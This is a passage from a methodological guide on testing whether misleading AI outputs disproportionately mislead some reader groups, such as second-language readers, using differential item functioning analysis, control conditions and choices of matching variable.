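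This design reveals little about any single output, because each one has few readers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 judge in advance whether the prices of 64 used cars were reasonable. It was wrong about a quarter of them. Each of 240 participants saw 16 of the cars, so each judgement had about 60 readers, divided among four styles of presentation. About 15 people therefore read each exact text, which is enough to compare the styles on average but too few to test one output for DIF. Rewritten outputs are also less realistic than saved replies, because no user ever received them.

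If people chat freely and the replies are sorted into families afterwards, each person's question determines which reply they get. People who get the confusing replies may then differ from the rest in ways that matching on knowledge won't remove.

### Questions that reveal a false belief

When the AI output is an answer to a question, the researcher should ask readers to solve the problem it addresses, such as whether Dana can leave early with a month's notice. Asking whether the chatbot's reply seemed accurate measures trust, and people can act on an answer they rated as doubtful.

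Yazan and colleagues offered four options for each question: the correct answer, the chatbot's wrong answer, and two other wrong answers that also appear in web searches. They gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. This makes its mistakes realistic, but a participant who searched the web could find the same wrong answer there and seem to have got it from the chatbot.

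After each question they also asked which option the chatbot had chosen, and they excluded anyone who got this wrong more than three times out of six. The check is useful because it separates people who rejected the chatbot's answer from people who never took it in. But using it to exclude participants from a DIF study is risky. Second-language readers may fail it because they found the reply hard to follow, and dropping them would remove the people the study is about. It is safer to record the failures and run the analysis with and without those participants.

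Explanations need a different question, because an explanation can leave readers with a false belief that extends beyond the case it describes. In the dermatology experiments, one explanation cited a harmless mole's asymmetry as a sign of melanoma. A reader could reject the diagnosis and still conclude that every asymmetrical mole is cancerous. Asking whether a harmless mole can be asymmetrical would detect that belief. The verdict and the explanation can also be wrong independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, describes work on correct predictions with faulty explanations. A question about the verdict alone would miss any harm from those explanations.

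The person who writes such a question usually knows which false inference to look for, so the question may detect more of it than a broader test would. Education research has a similar problem. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024) cites two meta-analyses of school programmes in which effects were larger when researchers had developed the tests themselves, by 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.27 in science. One precaution is to ask two questions about each output and have someone who hasn't read the output write one of them.

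A warning can fail because people don't notice it, don't understand it or don't act on it, and each failure needs its own measurement. Suppose the lease reply ends with "This may not apply to fixed-term tenancies." The researcher first records what people do, such as whether they open a copy of Dana's lease offered on the page, because any question about the warning would prompt them to act on it. Then the reply disappears, and they pick its warning from a list of four. Finally, everyone sees the warning again and says which of several tenants it applies to.

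Everyone should answer the final question, including those who overlooked the warning. If only people who noticed the warning went on, and fewer second-language readers noticed it, the second-language readers who remained would be unusually attentive. Measuring separately whether people noticed the warning and whether they understood it also helps in choosing a repair, because a larger warning won't help people who saw it and misread it.

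Whether people act on a warning is the hardest part to interpret, because checking seems to be largely a habit. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages 199 participants opened. Of these participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to these visits. A group that checks more after a warning may also check more without one, so the researcher needs to show the same output without the warning to other people in each group. This procedure for warnings is a suggestion, and nobody has yet established it as a test for AI outputs.

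### Separating misled responses from other errors

Two invented results for the Dana question show what a study would miss if it scored answers only as right or wrong. Each group has 100 readers, all with the same unassisted score. The correct answer is "no", the misled response is "yes", and the remaining readers chose another wrong answer.

| Case | Group | Correct | Misled | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
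| More errors of every kind | First-language | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| More errors of every kind | Second-language | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| More misled responses only | First-language | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| More misled responses only | Second-language | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Scoring answers as right or wrong would flag the upper case but miss the lower one, because both groups there have 60 correct answers. Counting misled responses against all other responses gives an odds ratio of 1.71 in both cases, so it flags both but doesn't distinguish them. The difference appears only among the wrong answers, where "yes" makes up half of each group's errors in the upper case, but half of the first-language readers' errors and three-quarters of the second-language readers' in the lower case.

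Testers call the wrong options in a multiple-choice question distractors. Differential distractor functioning (DDF) means that people from two groups with the same ability differ in how strongly a particular distractor attracts them. Hladká and Martinková (2020), in *difNLR*, describe free software that tests for it with the following model, applied to each wrong option *k*:

log [P(option *k*) / P(correct answer)] = *a* × (*X* − *b*)

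Here *X* is the matching score, and each wrong option has its own *a* and *b*. A person whose score is *b* is as likely to choose the wrong option as the correct answer, and *a* determines how quickly the odds between the two change with the score. A wrong option has DDF if its *a* or *b* differs between the groups.

Exam researchers use DDF mainly to find out which part of a question needs revision. Ciou (2024), in *Investigating Distractors with DIF in a College-Level Introductory Computing Assessment*, notes that an option can favour one group even when the question as a whole shows no DIF, as in the lower half of the table. The thesis also describes a 2007 study of about 45,000 students by Middleton and Laitusis, *Examining Test Items for Differential Distractor Functioning Among Students With Learning Disabilities*, which flagged 7 of 42 reading questions and 3 of 33 writing questions.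 *Using DDF in a Post Hoc Analysis to Understand Sources of DIF* (2009) examines the distractors in questions that already show DIF to find the cause.

Testing every distractor is likely to produce false positives. Ciou's data came from 259 students, 100 of them women, who answered 27 questions with four wrong options each. If none of those 108 options had DDF, tests at the usual 5% level would still flag about five. A study of AI outputs can run fewer tests, because the output identifies the wrong option that matters. The researcher can plan one comparison per output and use the other errors only to help interpret the result.

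*The Decision to Verify* offers weak evidence that this coding matters in practice. When the study's chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people gave the chatbot's answer (a log-odds difference of 0.72, p = 0.03). An analysis of accuracy alone would have shown only a smaller, non-significant effect (a log-odds difference of −0.29, p = 0.35). Both estimates suggest that people did worse with the warm version, but their margins of error are wide, so the contrast between them could be partly chance.

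### The control condition and excess DIF

One of the six questions in that experiment was "Which single man-eating animal is responsible for the most deaths ever?" The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, which killed people in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. The chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Someone who doesn't know the expression "man-eating", or who misses that "single" means one individual animal, could easily choose the mosquito without seeing the chatbot's answer. If second-language readers chose it more often than first-language readers after seeing that answer, the question's wording might be the entire cause.

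The control condition measures how much of the difference comes from the question. Other people from the same two groups answer it without the misleading output, and the researcher subtracts one DIF value from the other:

Excess DIF = DIF with the misleading output − DIF in the control condition

Each DIF value is the focal group's log-odds minus the reference group's at the same unassisted score. Excess DIF is the difference between two of these values. Although the term is new, excess DIF is calculated as an ordinary interaction between group and condition.

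In the lease example, 25% of first-language readers and 40% of second-language readers answered "yes" after reading the output, a log-odds difference of 0.69. To interpret this difference, we need to know how the same kinds of people answer without reading the output.

| First-language, "yes" without output | Second-language, "yes" without output | DIF in control | DIF with output | Excess DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
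| 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the output accounts for the whole difference, while in the bottom row the question alone produces almost the same DIF. In that row, the gap still grows from 8 to 15 percentage points once people read the output, because the same difference in log-odds is a smaller percentage-point gap when the proportions are small. Excess DIF near zero therefore doesn't mean that the output harmed both groups equally by every measure, and a company deciding how many people an output harms should also look at the percentages.

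Exam research offers a precedent for this approach. *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* describes studies in which researchers construct questions specially to test an idea about the cause of DIF, and it treats the randomised studies as experiments about cause and effect. Randomly assigning who sees the misleading output likewise allows the experiment to show whether that output widened the gap between the groups. Because researchers cannot randomly assign who grew up speaking English, the reason these readers are more susceptible could still be language, schooling or something else that differs between the groups.

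### With no AI, or with a correct answer?

A control group that answers the question without seeing the AI output shows most clearly how hard the question is. But the two conditions then differ in more than the false content, because people who see the output also have more to read and know that an AI has offered an opinion.

A correct version of similar length removes those differences, but it misleads so few readers that the gap between groups is hard to estimate. If only 2 of 100 first-language readers and 4 of 100 second-language readers still give the misled response, the odds ratio is about 2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 11, which is too uncertain to be of much use as a baseline to subtract.

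A correct-output control also exaggerates the effect of deference. Suppose 20% of first-language readers and 40% of second-language readers always adopt the AI's answer. Everyone else ignores it, and 10% of them give the misled response on their own. The wording affects both groups the same way. The results would be as follows.

| Condition | First-language, misled | Second-language, misled | DIF |
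|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | 28% | 46% | 0.78 |
| No output | 10% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Correct output | 8% | 6% | −0.31 |

Excess DIF is 0.78 against the no-output control and 1.09 against the correct-output control. The second figure is higher because the more deferential group gains more from correct advice and loses more from wrong advice. Neither figure is evidence about the sentence the readers saw. A researcher who used only the correct-output control could easily mistake a general habit of following the AI for a serious fault in one text.

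The best design uses all three conditions and measures excess DIF against the question asked alone. The correct output then shows how each group responds to good advice. This needn't triple the number of participants. With three versions of the questionnaire, each question can appear with the misleading output in one, the correct output in another and no output in the third. Everyone answers a third of the questions in each condition, so the same people serve as the misled group for some questions and the control group for others. Yazan and colleagues rotated right and wrong answers in much this way, but they had no condition without a chatbot and no unassisted score. A DIF study would need to add both.

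### Before and after, in the same person

Each person can also serve as their own control by answering the question alone, seeing the output, and then answering again. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed five public experiments with a total of 1,074 participants and compared people's accuracy before and after they received identifiably wrong advice. Accuracy on those cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0% in an experiment on judging art, and from 51.0% to 43.9% among dermatology professionals judging skin conditions.

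A trip-planning experiment shows why the test needs people's first answers, given before they see the AI's advice. Without them, the difficulty of a task could be mistaken for harm from the AI. After misleading advice, accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, but the accuracy of the first answers had varied in much the same way. On average, accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7%, and task complexity no longer had a significant effect once Liu controlled for the first answers (p = 0.12).

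Liu's measure averages each person's results over several misleading cases. For DIF, the researcher instead has to average over people for each output, and count misled responses rather than measure accuracy. Excess DIF is then the DIF in the second answers minus the DIF in the first.

This design needs fewer participants because differences between individuals largely cancel out. It has become the norm in research on AI advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it at least in part. But people seldom write down an answer before they ask a chatbot, and writing one down may make them more reluctant to change it, as the dermatology physicians' results suggest. If committing to an answer first protects one group more than the other, the estimate of excess DIF will be wrong for real users, and collecting more data will not correct it.

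People may also change their minds because they get a second look, so some participants should answer twice without seeing any output in between. Separate randomised groups are better for estimating what happens to actual users. The before-and-after design suits a first screening of many outputs, or a focal group that is hard to recruit.

### Why correct outputs belong in the test

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A test that shows only misleading outputs can't detect under-reliance. On such a test, a group that rejected everything an AI wrote would give few misled responses and look well protected, even though it would also miss every useful correction.

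In the art experiment that Liu reanalysed, people whose accuracy held up better under wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). In another of the reanalysed experiments, dermatology professionals kept 85% of their right first answers when the AI was wrong, against 67% in the art experiment, but corrected only 10% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, against 31%. The tasks were different, so this comparison is loose, but if the test had included only wrong advice, the professionals would have seemed simply more discerning.

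Those percentages come from two common measures. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they correct when the AI is right. Both are good descriptions but poor substitutes for excess DIF. A group with less knowledge has fewer right first answers, probably on easier questions, so the two groups' percentages are based on different questions. Both measures also leave out cases where someone was wrong at first and then adopted the AI's wrong answer.

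Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used an older measure, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. This includes people who had already given the AI's wrong answer before seeing it, and people who chose a different wrong answer. A difference between groups on this measure could come from the question alone.

Mishra and colleagues show why it is useful to report responses to right and wrong advice separately. The barest presentation gave only the AI's overall verdict on a car's price. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. People followed correct advice more often with the fullest version than with the barest (77.4% of the time against 67.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The extra information apparently made them agree more often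 without making them better at spotting errors. If an output led one group to give more misled responses, and a matching correct output led the same group to give more right answers, the likely cause would be deference.

The mix of right and wrong outputs also affects participants' behaviour. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, an AI's advice became much worse after 20 moves. Among players who relied on it, the share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five moves, then rose to 33% over the following five, as if they were starting to discount the advice. Participants who see many bad outputs in a row may become warier than ordinary users. Misleading outputs should therefore be a minority, appear in random order, and be equally common for both groups. Otherwise, a group that saw more errors early on would seem harder to mislead by the end.

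## Choosing the matching variable

DIF compares people who are alike on a characteristic the researcher chooses. Matching on that characteristic removes whatever part of the group difference comes from it. If second-language readers know less about leases, matching on knowledge of leases removes that disadvantage from the result, while matching on years of schooling leaves most of it in. Two researchers who match on different characteristics are answering different questions, so they could report different DIF for the same output and both be right.

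Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, describe the choice of matching variable in terms of causes. One of their examples is a 2019 algebra question from New York State, which students could solve only if they knew that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle has three. English learners might do worse on it because they learned less algebra from lessons in a language they hadn't mastered, or because they know the algebra but not the prefixes "bi" and "tri". Testers accept a gap caused by differences in algebra, since that is what the exam is meant to measure, but not one caused by vocabulary. Matching students on algebra removes the acceptable part of the gap and leaves the unfair part.

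An exam's subject determines which ability to match test takers on, but an AI output doesn't test a subject, so someone has to decide which differences between users the developer should be responsible for.

### What each candidate would show

The table lists five possible matching variables for the lease study and what DIF against second-language readers would mean with each.

| Matching variable | Meaning of a positive result |
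|---|---|
| Score on the study's other AI-assisted items | This output misleads second-language readers more than their responses to the other outputs would predict. |
| Unassisted score | It misleads them more than first-language readers who solve similar problems equally well without AI. |
| Prior knowledge | It misleads them more than first-language readers who know as many of the relevant facts. |
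| Reading proficiency | It misleads them more than first-language readers who read English equally well. |
| Education | It misleads them more than first-language readers with as much schooling. |

The unassisted score is close to a measure of prior knowledge, but it also depends on reasoning and some reading. A tenant may know that a fixed-term lease runs until its end date and still get the question about Dana wrong. A test of prior knowledge can use short true-or-false statements, which a researcher can translate into each person's first language.

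Education is easy to record but is a poor matching variable. People with the same degree can know very different amounts about leases, so apparent DIF after matching on education may be little more than impact, a real difference between the groups in how much they know about leases.

An unassisted score can also be too broad. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* gives the example of two people with equal total scores but opposite strengths in two skills, and warns that such a total matches people badly when the skills are only weakly related. Suppose half the unassisted questions are about deposits and half are about ending a lease. Recent immigrants may have paid a deposit but never ended a lease in their new country. At the same total score, they would know less than other tenants about ending a lease, and the output about Dana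 would seem to have DIF even if its wording were harmless. The researcher should match on questions about the output's topic or include both part-scores in the analysis.

### Matching on the cause

Suppose the output about Dana misleads only people who read English too poorly to understand "barring". In the invented results below, everyone has the same unassisted score.

| Group | Strong readers, misled | Weak readers, misled | Whole group, misled |
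|---|---|---|---|
| First-language | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Second-language | 8 of 40 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |

Matching people on the unassisted score alone gives an odds ratio of 2. If the researcher also matches on reading proficiency, the odds ratio falls to 1, because strong readers do equally well in both groups, as do weak readers. This removes the DIF, but the output still misleads 18 more second-language readers than first-language readers.

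Matching users on English reading ability would be a mistake in an audit that asks whether an output puts second-language readers at a disadvantage, because difficulty with English is much of the reason to study them as a group. A company that matched on reading ability could truthfully report no DIF while its output still contained the word "barring", which misleads those readers.

Matching on reading ability is useful after a researcher has found DIF and wants to know why it occurs. If the DIF disappears, reading ability is a plausible explanation. If it remains, the researcher should look for another explanation, such as unfamiliarity with local housing law or greater deference.

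That is still only a clue, because people who read English well may also have lived in the country longer. In their review of the field, *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, Wallin and Huang (2026) make a similar point about adding a measure of how people approach a question, such as response time. If the group difference then shrinks, that doesn't prove the recorded behaviour caused the DIF, and the size of the drop doesn't show how much of the DIF the behaviour explains.

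An experiment would give better evidence. For the bicycle question, Suk and Lyu suggest a short lesson on the two prefixes before the exam. In the lease study, a researcher could give a random half of the readers a definition of "barring" and see whether the DIF shrinks. Suk and Lyu's method assumes that one could change students' vocabulary without changing how much algebra they know, which is plausible for two prefixes but less so for English as a whole.

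Researchers can also match on reading ability by accident. If the unassisted questions are long and use difficult English, they partly test reading. A second-language reader who gets 12 out of 20 then probably knows more about leases than a first-language reader with the same score. This extra knowledge makes the second-language reader somewhat less likely to be misled, which hides part of the DIF. If difficult wording lowers second-language readers' scores by the equivalent of 0.3 standard deviations of knowledge, and each standard deviation changes the log-odds of a misled response by 1, the DIF estimate will be about 0.3 log-odds too low. The unassisted questions should therefore be in plain English, even though the outputs are not.

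### When most outputs mislead the same group

Matching users on the other AI-assisted items is very similar to matching on the total score, as exam researchers do, but it can fail completely if the AI outputs share a fault.

Suppose a study has 20 wrong outputs, and each misleads 25% of first-language readers and 40% of second-language readers with the same knowledge of leases, which is an odds ratio of 2. A typical first-language reader is misled by 5 outputs and a typical second-language reader by 8. If the researcher matches readers on this total, the second-language reader with 8 is paired with a first-language reader who also has 8, and who probably knows less about leases. Because both were misled by 40% of the outputs, they look alike on each one, and the analysis flags no outputs even though all 20 have the same substantial DIF.

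Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022) state in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* that a total score is a good matching variable only if no item has DIF, or if the items that favour one group cancel out those that favour the other. They call both assumptions unlikely, and the second is especially doubtful for AI outputs. If one model wrote all the outputs in the same style, any difficulty with that style would probably put the same readers at a disadvantage each time.

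Exam researchers try to avoid the problem by matching people only on anchor items. But choosing an item as an anchor doesn't make it free of DIF. Wallin and Huang show the effect of a bad choice in an example with five items, three of them without DIF. The bottom row of the table is a rough calculation of the result if people were matched on the total score instead.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
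|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Estimate with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Rough estimate with the total score | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the worst item appears to have no DIF, and the three sound items appear to have large DIF in the opposite direction. The analysis also overestimates the focal group's ability by 0.8. Both versions of the analysis fit the responses equally well, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

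Matching on the total score produces a milder version of the same distortion. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (Scott, Fayers and colleagues, 2010) calls this pseudo-DIF. The matching makes the log-odds differences between groups add up to roughly zero across the items, so real DIF in one item creates apparent DIF in the opposite direction in the others. With only two items, the estimates are equal and opposite, and the responses can't show which item has the real DIF.

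Purification is the usual remedy when the matching score includes items with DIF. In its simplest form, the researcher runs the analysis, removes the flagged items from the matching score, and runs it again. In the iterative form, this continues until two runs in a row flag the same items. Henninger and colleagues report that both forms detect more DIF than an analysis without purification, and that the iterative form helps most when many items have DIF. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) adds that purification improves detection when most DIF favors the same group, but can reduce it when DIF is balanced between groups. Zwick recommends purification when the pattern of DIF is unknown.

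Purification can't correct the matching score when most items have DIF. When all 20 outputs have the same DIF, the first run flags none of them, so there is nothing to remove. When a few outputs have no DIF, purification can make the score worse. If item 1 in the five-item example had no DIF, items 2 to 4 had 0.6 and item 5 had 0.8, matching on the total would give about −0.52 for item 1, 0.08 for items 2 to 4 and 0.28 for item 5. Item 1 would look the most biased even though it is the only item without DIF. If purification removed it, every item left in the matching score would have DIF.

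Newer methods choose the scale that makes the items' DIF values as small as possible overall. In the simplest model, this sets the median DIF to zero. Wallin and Huang note that this gives the right answer in their original example, where the median is zero. In the changed example the median is 0.6, so the method would find no DIF in items 2 to 4 and a large effect in item 1. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that several ways of choosing anchors from the data depend on the unstated assumption that many items have no DIF. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction among the field's unsolved problems.

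Smaller amounts of contamination also weaken DIF detection. In the dissertation *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis*, Scott (2014) simulated tests in which 10% or 20% of the items had DIF. The three detection methods in the study generally did worse when the matching score included those items.

Unlike many exams, a study of AI outputs can take its anchors from outside the material it is testing. It can use questions that people answer without AI, which faults in the outputs can't affect. These questions may still have DIF, but the researcher can check each one in a pilot study and drop or reword the bad ones. Correct AI outputs would be poor anchors, because a group that defers more to the AI will score higher on them than its knowledge would predict.

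If the anchors are chosen using the same data as the final results, ordinary p-values and confidence intervals are unreliable because they don't account for that selection. Choosing the anchors in a separate pilot avoids this problem too. Henninger and colleagues also note that purification may leave one set of items in the score when comparing younger and older people, and another when comparing language groups. An audit of several groups is easier to interpret if one fixed set of unassisted questions works for all of them.

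### When the score is unreliable

Even a matching score with no DIF contains noise. Its reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability, so a reliability of 0.6 means that 40% of the variation is noise. When two groups differ in average ability, this noise can make an item appear to have DIF when it has none.

Two people with the same score can have different expected abilities if their groups' averages differ. For example, true ability might average 0.4 standard deviations among first-language readers and −0.4 among second-language readers, and one person from each group might score exactly 0. The first-language reader scored below their group's average and was probably a little unlucky, while the second-language reader scored above theirs and was probably a little lucky. With a reliability of 0.6, the best guess of true ability lies 60% of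 the way from the group's average to the person's score. That is 0.16 for the first-language reader and −0.16 for the second-language reader, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations.

If each standard deviation of ability changes the log-odds of a misled response by 1, the false DIF is approximately:

(1 − reliability) × gap in average ability × slope = (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 × 1 = 0.32

That is an odds ratio of 1.38. If 25% of first-language readers gave the misled response, about 31% of second-language readers with the same score would too, even though the output was equally likely to mislead equally knowledgeable readers in both groups. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more convincing.

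*Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) identifies this mismatch between observed scores and true ability as a source of false DIF in exams. In a simulation by Riley, however, two common DIF methods produced false alarms at close to the intended rate of 5%, even when groups differed greatly in ability. Only one method exceeded that rate, in the condition with 500 people per group and the largest ability gap tested.

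The two results are compatible. Riley's simulation used the Rasch model, which assumes that every item is equally good at separating strong from weak test takers. Wallin and Huang explain that in this model, if no item has DIF, people with the same total score have the same chance of answering any given item correctly, whatever their group's average ability. This holds only if the total includes the item under study. Scott and colleagues report that including it also makes DIF detection more accurate in practice. But an unassisted score excludes the AI item, so Riley's result may not hold.

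Adding unassisted questions reduces false DIF by making the matching score more reliable. If 10 questions have a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula for lengthening a test gives 0.75 for 20 similar questions and 0.82 for 30. The false DIF in the example would fall from 0.32 with 10 questions to 0.20 with 20 and 0.15 with 30.

Very short tests are hardly worth using for matching. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people, most of whom answered only three questions alone before working with an AI model. The typical standard error of one person's estimated ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation of ability across the whole sample, 0.85. Riedl and Weidmann could still study patterns across the sample without making claims about individuals, but DIF matching depends on each person's score.

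Researchers can also correct the scores. One method is to replace each person's score with the best guess of their true ability, as in the example above, and match on the corrected values. A first-language reader who scored −0.27 would be comparable with a second-language reader who scored 0.27. Grading people this way would be unfair, since it marks them down for their group's average, but nobody in the study receives a grade. Suk and Lyu suggest another method, in which researchers draw several plausible abilities for each person, repeat the DIF analysis with each set and combine the results. The draws must allow the groups to have different averages, or the error will return.

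Subtracting the control condition's DIF to get excess DIF removes this error only if ability affects responses equally in both conditions. If the slope for ability were 1 with the output and 0.5 without it, half of the false 0.32 would remain.

### When the matching variable defines the groups

Researchers often want to know whether AI outputs mislead novices more than experts. If they define novices as people with low scores on a knowledge test and then match on the same test, no novice will have the same score as an expert. For example, novices might score 2 to 9 out of 20 and experts 12 to 20. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extending each group's trend to scores where that group has no data. One condition of Suk and Lyu's method is overlap, which means that at every level of ability there must be some chance of finding members of both groups.

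*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, the exam study described earlier, shows how badly the choice of matching variable can go wrong. It split the class at the median ability and then matched students on the same ability estimate, which produced the difference of 76.61 log-odds on one question, in favour of the stronger half. The study also had only 45 students, and its analysis covered 17 of the 22 questions because everyone gave the same answer to the other five.

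The study's other figures for that question imply that only one or two of the 45 students got it wrong, which may explain the result. Suppose the only wrong answer came from a student just below the median. A regression can fit this perfectly by making the chance of a correct answer fall steeply as ability rises, then jump back up at the median. The steeper the fall and the bigger the jump, the better the fit, so the estimates grow without limit until the software stops. The size of the final number then depends on where the calculation ended, so it doesn't measure bias.

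The study suggests that unmeasured characteristics, such as familiarity with the wording, might explain the result. But the two groups were defined by estimated ability, so no student in one group had the same estimate as a student in the other. The same design with 4,500 students would probably give less absurd numbers, but it still couldn't compare equally able students from the two groups.

A better definition of a novice uses something other than the test score, such as training or time in practice. A lease study could compare people who have completed a course in housing law with people who haven't, or housing advisers in their first year with those who have at least five years' experience. Trained people will usually know more, but some will score no higher than well-informed laypeople, and a DIF analysis can compare these two groups. In the study by Chen, Li and colleagues described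 earlier, tutors and non-tutors were about equally accurate without AI, which suggests that the overlap in scores can be large.

This definition also makes the result more useful, because it would show whether training protects people from a misleading output more than their unaided ability alone would, perhaps by teaching them to check advice. It would not measure the harm novices suffer because they know less, so the researcher should report impact for that.

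A regression can use the number of years in practice directly, so the researcher doesn't have to divide people into two groups. Henninger and colleagues observe that researchers often split a continuous characteristic at the median because standard methods compare only a few groups, although it may not be clear where a valid dividing line lies. If the researcher lets the data choose the dividing line, the analysis has to account for that search.

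Before collecting the main data, the researcher should check how many people from each group fall in each score range. If only 30 of 150 experts have scores that any novice reached, the result applies to unusually weak experts and unusually strong novices. Some of them will be in that range by luck, which creates false DIF. If the groups' average abilities differ by 2 standard deviations and the test's reliability is 0.6, the false DIF would be about 0.8 log-odds, an odds ratio of 2.2, so an accurate test matters even more for novices and experts than for language groups.

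### Ability with AI, ability without it, and deference

The 667 people in Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered some alone, then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann used these responses to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI.

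People's ability with AI and their ability without it had a correlation of 0.34 in the full sample and 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79) among those who had answered six questions alone instead of three. The second figure is probably the better guide because it is based on more evidence about each person. A correlation of 0.64 means that ability without AI accounts for about 41% of the variation in ability with AI. Both models are now old, and the relationship could be different with an AI that is nearly always right.

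An unassisted score and an AI-assisted score would match different people with each other. A matching variable has to make the groups comparable in the respect the researcher has chosen, so an unassisted score can be suitable even though it leaves much of people's performance with AI unexplained. For example, people vary in how well they question an AI, but this variation only adds noise, without creating DIF, if the two groups are alike in this skill. If the groups differ, the study should report that difference instead of removing it by matching.

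Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset is closer to a DIF study because people saw fixed advice and couldn't chat with the AI. It comes from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or solved logic problems from a law school admission test. Of these, 1,338 saw an AI's answer, its confidence and in some conditions an explanation. The AI was wrong on 23 of the 120 items. People who saw its advice did worse on all 23 than people working alone, by 11 to 14 percentage points on average depending on the task.

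Riedl and Weidmann separated judgement from deference by giving each person a value for each. A higher judgement value raises the log-odds of a correct answer on every item. A higher deference value raises them when the AI is right and lowers them by the same amount when it is wrong. People's deference varied about half as much as their judgement on the book reviews, and nearly as much on the beer reviews and logic problems. On the beer reviews, the standard deviation was 0.67 for deference and 0.74 for judgement.

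Another reason to avoid the AI-assisted score as the main matching variable is that people can score well by following the AI when it is usually right. A knowledgeable person and a deferential one might both get 40 out of 50, and matching would treat them as equally able, but the next wrong output would mislead the deferential person more easily. If second-language readers were more deferential, matching on this score would pair them with first-language readers who know more, which would exaggerate the DIF. Matching on a score built only from wrong outputs hides DIF instead, as in the example with 20 outputs. The result would therefore depend on the AI's error rate in the study.

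Riedl and Weidmann did not compare deference between language groups, so it isn't known whether second-language readers defer more. Suppose they do, by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, and that every output is equally clear to both groups. Suppose also that each question has two options and that everyone is matched on a perfectly reliable unassisted score. Every wrong output then has DIF of about 0.4, an odds ratio of 1.5. If the researcher tests 20 wrong outputs one at a time, some will show statistically significant DIF and others won't, mostly by chance. The researcher might then rewrite the ones with significant DIF, even though they are as clear to second-language readers as to the other group.

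The researcher should report the average DIF across the wrong outputs and how far each one is from that average. If 19 outputs have DIF near 0.4 and one has 1.2, the outlier is worth examining more closely. The average also matters because it shows that the system as a whole misleads the group more easily. A developer would have to respond with a change that affects every answer, such as showing the AI's advice only after users have tried the question themselves.

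A high average could come from deference or from difficult wording throughout. Responses to correct outputs help distinguish the two.

Researchers can also match people on deference, their general tendency to follow AI, estimated from their responses to other right and wrong outputs. A positive result would then mean that an output misleads second-language readers more than their deference predicts. This helps find unusual outputs, but as the main analysis it would again match on the cause of the difference being tested. It would miss a system that misleads one group more because that group trusts everything it writes.

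### A recommended default and a check

For most studies, the best default matching variable is an unassisted score on 20 to 30 short questions about the same topic as the outputs. Matching on this score compares people who could have done equally well alone, which is close to what a developer or regulator would want to know. Faults that the outputs share can't affect this score, whereas matching on an AI-assisted score could hide them. The result also still includes group differences in reading and in deference to the AI, which an audit needs to detect. This recommendation draws on evidence from exams and AI advice, but no study has yet tested it on AI users in the two groups.

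People should answer these questions before they see any outputs, because an output might teach them something. The questions should be in plain English, and none should be reused as test items. The researcher should pilot the questions to check them for DIF and estimate their reliability within each group, then correct the scores for the remaining measurement error. Online participants may secretly ask a chatbot for answers. If second-language readers did this more often than first-language readers, their scores would overstate what they know and create false DIF against them. It is safer to supervise the session for at least part of the sample.

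The researcher should then repeat the analysis with a second matching variable, chosen before seeing the results. A test of prior knowledge in each person's first language is a good choice because it should have different weaknesses from the unassisted score. Wallin and Huang recommend comparing results across plausible matching variables and reporting any disagreement. This comparison shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of variable, though it can't show which variable is right.

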